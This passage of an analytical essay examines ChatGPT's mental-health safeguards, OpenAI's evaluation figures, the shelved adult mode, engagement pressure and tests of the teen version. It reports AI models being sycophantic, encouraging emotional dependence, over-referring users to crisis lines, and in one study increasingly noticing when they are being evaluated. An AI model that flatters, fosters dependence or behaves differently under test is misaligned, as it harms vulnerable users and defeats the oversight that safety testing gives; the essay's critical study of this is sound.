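Outside evidence is mixed. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning chatbot behaviour rose from turn to turn, most steeply with simulated manic and psychotic users. Some of that rise must come from the simulated users, which were designed to push until the chatbot failed. MindEval tested how well 12 models, including GPT-5, conduct something like therapy, and performance was worse at 40 turns than at 20. Sword Health, the digital health company that made MindEval, has a commercial interest in the subject, which RicardoRei (2025), its head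 of AI research, made plain when announcing the test on a forum.

Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested how five models responded to a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis, and posted the results in April 2026. The models that scored well on safety became more cautious as the conversations went on, 404 Media reported. GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and refused to draft a letter based on the user's delusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. A long conversation gives a model more evidence that something is wrong, and a model that has learned to use that evidence can respond more safely as the conversation continues. Long conversations therefore need not weaken every model's safeguards.

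Most of these conversations were very short compared with the thousands of exchanges alleged in the Raine case. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped at ten turns, and Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides.

### From 95% reliable to 50% better

In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its updated model was over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. Seven months later, it announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that "safe-response performance" in long suicide and self-harm conversations had improved by 50%.

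The 95% and 50% figures cannot describe the same test if the 50% means a rise in the share of safe replies, which is the natural reading. A model that is already 95% reliable can only improve by about 5%. A rate can grow by half only if it starts at 67% or lower, and by 50 percentage points only if it starts at 50% or lower. The figures are consistent only if OpenAI meant that unsafe replies fell by half, for example from 5% to 2.5%, and it did not publish the rates that would show which it meant.

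The most likely explanation is that the May test was much harder. OpenAI designed it around risk that becomes clear only gradually, where earlier parts of the conversation change the meaning of a later request. In that case both claims can be true, but the 95% figure covered a narrower problem than many readers would have assumed. Before the May update, models were apparently still failing on at least a third of the harder cases.

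That update also introduced safety summaries to address risk spread over several chats. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them when a serious safety concern arises later. For example, if a user expresses suicidal intent on Monday and asks a practical question in a new chat on Wednesday, the second chat would look harmless without the note. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. With this and related training, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

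In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good, but some summaries may still contain mistakes, and a false note that someone was suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later chats. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that such effects are rare.

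The bigger limitation is that the summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not yet delusions, mania or emotional reliance. These often develop over weeks, so safeguards against them would seem to need such a memory at least as much.

### What a score per message means for a whole chat

OpenAI has also moved to tests that resemble long conversations more closely. In a dynamic multi-turn evaluation, a simulated user reacts to whatever the model writes, so each conversation can take a different course. The older tests score only the final reply in a fixed dialogue. The dynamic ones score every reply and report the share that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for that August's models, gives these results:

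| Model | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 0.839 | 0.996 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.911 | 0.977 | 0.965 |

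In the dynamic test for self-harm, the share of replies that broke the policy fell from 14.8% to 3.3% in June 2026, then tripled to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. During that rise, the score on the older fixed test barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934, so OpenAI would have missed the setback without the dynamic test.

A score of 0.901 sounds high, but a person in crisis may receive many replies. If every reply had the same chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability of *n* faultless replies in a row would be

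P = *s*ⁿ

where *s* is the score per message. For 20 replies, GPT-5.6 Sol's score gives 0.901²⁰, or about 12%. The June model's 0.967 gives about 51%, and GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.816 less than 2%.

It is unrealistic, however, to assume that failures are independent. A model that has gone along with a user once is more likely to do so again, and some simulated users are much harder to handle than others, so failures probably cluster in certain conversations. At a score of 0.901, 20 replies contain about two failures on average. The share of conversations with no failures could be anywhere from almost zero, if the failures were spread evenly, to 90%, if they all fell in a tenth of the conversations. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing that share.

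None of these figures estimates how the models behave in ordinary use. The dynamic tests, like the fixed ones, concentrate on difficult cases. OpenAI also made the simulated users adversarial and ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, without the product's other safeguards. It called the fall in self-harm scores a statistically significant regression, but saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on live users. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The live result is somewhat reassuring, but as with GPT-5.1, bad replies may have been too rare for a live test to detect a real increase.

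The GPT-6 models followed in the autumn. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Transluce had found models weakest in this kind of case. OpenAI reran the dynamic mental-health tests for the October versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the models that most ChatGPT users now get. Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) reported that results had slipped again on self-harm and had also fallen on emotional reliance among teenagers, but that the models had become better at resisting users who deliberately try to break the safeguards over several turns. The self-harm decline may be on the fixed test, on which the August models had held steady.

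The same article reports OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6 models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated, in this case on whether they obey access restrictions. This is a problem for every test that uses simulated users, because a model that recognises a simulated patient might reply more carefully than it would to a real one. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised their audit, but the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.

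## Can better replies make up for product design and looser rules for adults?

On 14 October 2025, eleven days after the model update and thirteen days before OpenAI published figures on it, Sam Altman wrote that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems and would relax its restrictions. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica* that Altman promised a version that would behave "more like what people liked about 4o" and, from December, erotic conversations for verified adults. The press called the plan for erotic conversations "adult mode".

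Erotica drew most of the criticism, but the first promise was more directly related to the mental-health work. Many people had liked GPT-4o for its warmth and validation, and the new safeguards were partly meant to restrain both.

### The argument from 2021

Steven Adler begins his case against the plan with an episode from when he led product safety at OpenAI. In spring 2021, his team found that a customer's text-based role-playing game, which ran on OpenAI's models, often turned into sexual fantasies, some of them about children or violent abductions. Both players and the AI initiated these fantasies. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

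In his essay, as reprinted by DT Next, Adler writes that the team worried less about the erotica itself than about how intensely users became attached to chatbots. He says volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people with mental-health problems, and OpenAI had no tools to manage them safely. He argues that OpenAI should prove it is ready if it now thinks it is.

The New York Times investigation, which the Khaleej Times reprinted in November 2025, describes a similar dispute over Replika, a chatbot companion app that used OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed the companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought the arrangement was risky, while some colleagues argued that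 adults should be free to do what they wanted.

By October 2025, OpenAI had better tools, including a taxonomy and a test for emotional reliance, and its own measurements showed fewer bad replies. But it published no results on emotional reliance in erotic conversations. MIT Media Lab, which had earlier studied heavy users with OpenAI, found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but the model still faltered when users felt addicted to chatbots. That is close to what had worried Adler in 2021. His demand for proof was reasonable, although it does not show that erotica would harm many users.

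Altman replied that erotica was only one example of more freedom for adults and that the mental-health protections would stay. For teenagers, he said, ChatGPT would still put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." This answers people who object to erotica on moral grounds, but not Adler, who had written that his team did not want to police morality either and was asking whether the protections worked.

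### Users who found the safeguards too strict

Other users thought OpenAI had already gone too far. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it, and described benefits they did not get from the new model. Some found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but people in the #keep4o movement then told Nolan they worried about the company routing users to GPT-5 "without consent or notification".

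I'd be wrong to treat this as a symptom.

An adult who has chosen one model and gets another has a fair complaint about openness, even if the switch is clinically justified. Routing will also switch some users who are not in distress, because detectors make mistakes. The Replika episode suggests that taking a companion away can itself cause distress. But a user's report that a chatbot helps them cannot show whether they are becoming dependent on it. OpenAI could address much of the complaint about openness by telling users whenever it switches models, with little loss of safety.

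Clinicians have raised a narrower version of the concern, about unnecessary referrals. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5, praised the model for giving advice suited to a particular condition instead of a generic suggestion to call a hotline. A year later, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test by an American non-profit that rates media and technology for children, found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the clinical experts thought none called for one. Teenagers who see such referrals too often may stop reading them. This supports targeting the safeguards better, but not loosening them for people in danger.

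### How adult mode stalled

OpenAI announced an advisory council on the same day as Altman's post. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's members as experts on how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. But Belanger (2025) pointed out that the council had no suicide prevention expert, in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

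In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members warned that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", though Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch* reports that the member was describing what might happen without major updates to ChatGPT, a condition many accounts left out. OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. The council was only advisory, so its existence is little evidence of how much weight OpenAI gave its advice.

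The age checks were a serious problem because OpenAI's age-prediction system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be 12 million people. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The company could catch more minors by treating more doubtful cases as under 18, but it would then restrict more adults until they proved their age, adding to the complaint about over-restriction. If it misjudged 5% of 800 million adults, it would restrict 40 million of them.

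OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, postponed it again in early March, and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that engineers struggled to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that people inside the company had discussed dropping the plan altogether. The feature still had no launch date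 on 6 September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and there has been no sign of a launch since.

The outcome supports Adler's claim that OpenAI announced the plan before it was ready. The company ended up promising research on attachment, close to what he had asked for. The outcome does not show that erotica would have harmed users, because OpenAI never released it. Investors' doubts and faulty filters might also have stopped the plan even if the council had approved it. Altman's other promise went ahead, and by late November users could choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality. The more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant had scored lower than its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance.

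### Design choices outside the reply

OpenAI could leave out erotica, but a broader criticism concerns features that ChatGPT already has. A model policy covers what the chatbot should write to a lonely user, but not whether the app remembers last night's conversation, how long a session can run, or whether the company counts the user's return the next night as a success. A policy only partly controls tone, since it can restrain validation while other training goals encourage it. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, has called validation a choice.

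The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented example. The New York Times investigation found that, by then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI tested several versions on live users and released the one they preferred and were more likely to return to each day, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it too eager to keep conversations going. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI went back to its March version, which was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

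A Stanford experiment described in Platformer helps explain why users came back. More than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. Those who got sycophantic replies felt more justified in their behaviour and were less willing to patch up arguments. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that selects models by return rate can therefore end up rewarding the sycophancy that its safety policy is meant to remove.

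Commercial pressure continued after the October update. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said it tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. They often are, but a return rate counts both a student who finds the chatbot helpful and someone who has stopped seeing friends, so it needs to be read alongside a measure of emotional reliance.

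A rough calculation shows how far better replies could offset growth:

bad replies = users × sensitive messages per user × failure rate

If the failure rate falls by 65%, as OpenAI estimated for psychosis and for suicide, the number of sensitive messages would have to grow to about 2.9 times its previous level to cancel the gain. With the clinicians' figure of a 39% drop for psychosis, a 64% increase would be enough. A 5% rise in daily users is far below either threshold, so by this measure the better replies more than make up for it.

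The design argument is strongest against the calculation's assumption that harm comes from individual bad replies. Someone could withdraw from friends over thousands of messages with ChatGPT even if every reply complied with the policy. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and studied 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because loneliness may also lead people to use ChatGPT more.

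Casey Newton of Platformer noticed that OpenAI's own sample reply to an attached user ended by inviting more conversation. He expected a lasting conflict, with OpenAI trying to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users while making everyone more dependent on its products for work, entertainment and browsing. He suspected that some companies would eventually see emotional dependence as a sign of success. This was a prediction about motives, but the Code Orange memo, which became public a month later, makes it more plausible.

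The lawsuits make the stronger allegation that OpenAI knowingly traded safety for engagement. The Raine family's original complaint called their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their amended complaint, as Platformer summarised it, alleges that OpenAI shortened safety testing, weakened its self-harm safeguards to favour engagement, and told the model to stay on the subject and keep the chat going when a user brought up self-harm. Such an instruction would not be damning by itself, because ending a chat can leave a suicidal person alone. How damning it is depends largely on why OpenAI wrote it and what else OpenAI told the model to do. OpenAI, which denies causing the death, asked the public in February 2026 to reserve judgment, arguing that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. By then, a California court had coordinated some of the mental-health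 cases into one proceeding.

### What OpenAI changed in the product

Besides changing ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. These let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts about possible self-harm. Common Sense Media (2025) still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers that October. The organisation later argued in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

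Adults got a similar option in May 2026. With Trusted Contact, a user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff aim to review the case in under an hour. The contact then receives a short message without any of the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Unlike a hotline number in a reply, this involves a person who knows the user and has been told to check on them. But it covers only self-harm, and the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate.

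The most ambitious change was a version for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised break reminders, alerts about eating disorders, and a chatbot that would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts just before the launch and repeated the tests afterwards, with more than 4,000 prompts in all. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The replies to those prompts changed as follows:

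| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in replies that included any resource could easily be due to chance, but the ten-point fall in hotline referrals probably isn't. The test can't show that the teen version caused the changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and September, as Common Sense Media acknowledged. The organization also did not calculate how well its raters agreed. Its clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT reliably refused requests for sexual and romantic role-play.

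Several failures involved the app's design rather than the wording of the replies. During an escalating conversation about psychosis, the app asked the tester to choose between two responses from a new version of ChatGPT. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for a rating on the App Store. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions split across several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the time a teenager spends in the app.

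The parental alerts also did badly. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI said accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages. Some test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on weeks of account history, but it received four alerts in its main tests, which is too few to establish this.

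Age prediction also failed. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. A similar failure in adult mode would have given users who said they were children access to erotica.

Robbie Torney, who leads AI programs at Common Sense Media, says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that the new version wasn't "acting that differently" from the old one and that parents would have no way of knowing. Both before and after the launch, when testers said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) treats the launch as an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful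 features for adults whenever it likes. The test results also weaken that argument, because OpenAI had written a rule against encouraging dependence but had not yet got the model to follow it.

### Policy, design and law

Policy and design work best together. Alerts to parents depend on a good definition of danger, and a reply that urges a teenager to seek help is less persuasive if the app then asks for a rating. Memory can deepen a user's attachment, but the safety summaries that OpenAI added in May 2026 also use past chats to recognise risk. Even a simple design fix can backfire without clinical rules. Before the teen launch, nearly all replies to the 201 serious prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards only 13% did, while invitations to keep chatting remained. Newton had objected to a question that prolonged the conversation, while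 Common Sense Media objected to the loss of questions that assessed danger, so designers need a policy that distinguishes between the two kinds.

Adler and the Center for Humane Technology, in *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*, argue that voluntary measures will not be enough because competition pushes companies to cut corners. The Code Orange memo supports their argument, as does the fact that xAI already offered sexualised companions when Altman announced his plan. A company that makes its chatbot less engaging may lose users to a rival, whereas a law would bind every company. Adult mode is a mixed example. OpenAI shelved it although no law specifically forbade it, but did so partly for commercial reasons that could change. In the same week, it told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the top risks to its business.

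It is harder to say what the law should require. Requiring chatbots to mention a hotline whenever a user seems troubled could produce more replies like those to the ADHD prompts, and strict age checks would take away some of adults' privacy. Requiring companies to disclose information and allow testing is easier to defend. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to publish what triggers a parental alert and how long the alert takes to arrive, and to give independent researchers access before and after a release. If such a rule had been in force in August 2026, parents could have learned about the three-hour delay before they relied on the alerts.
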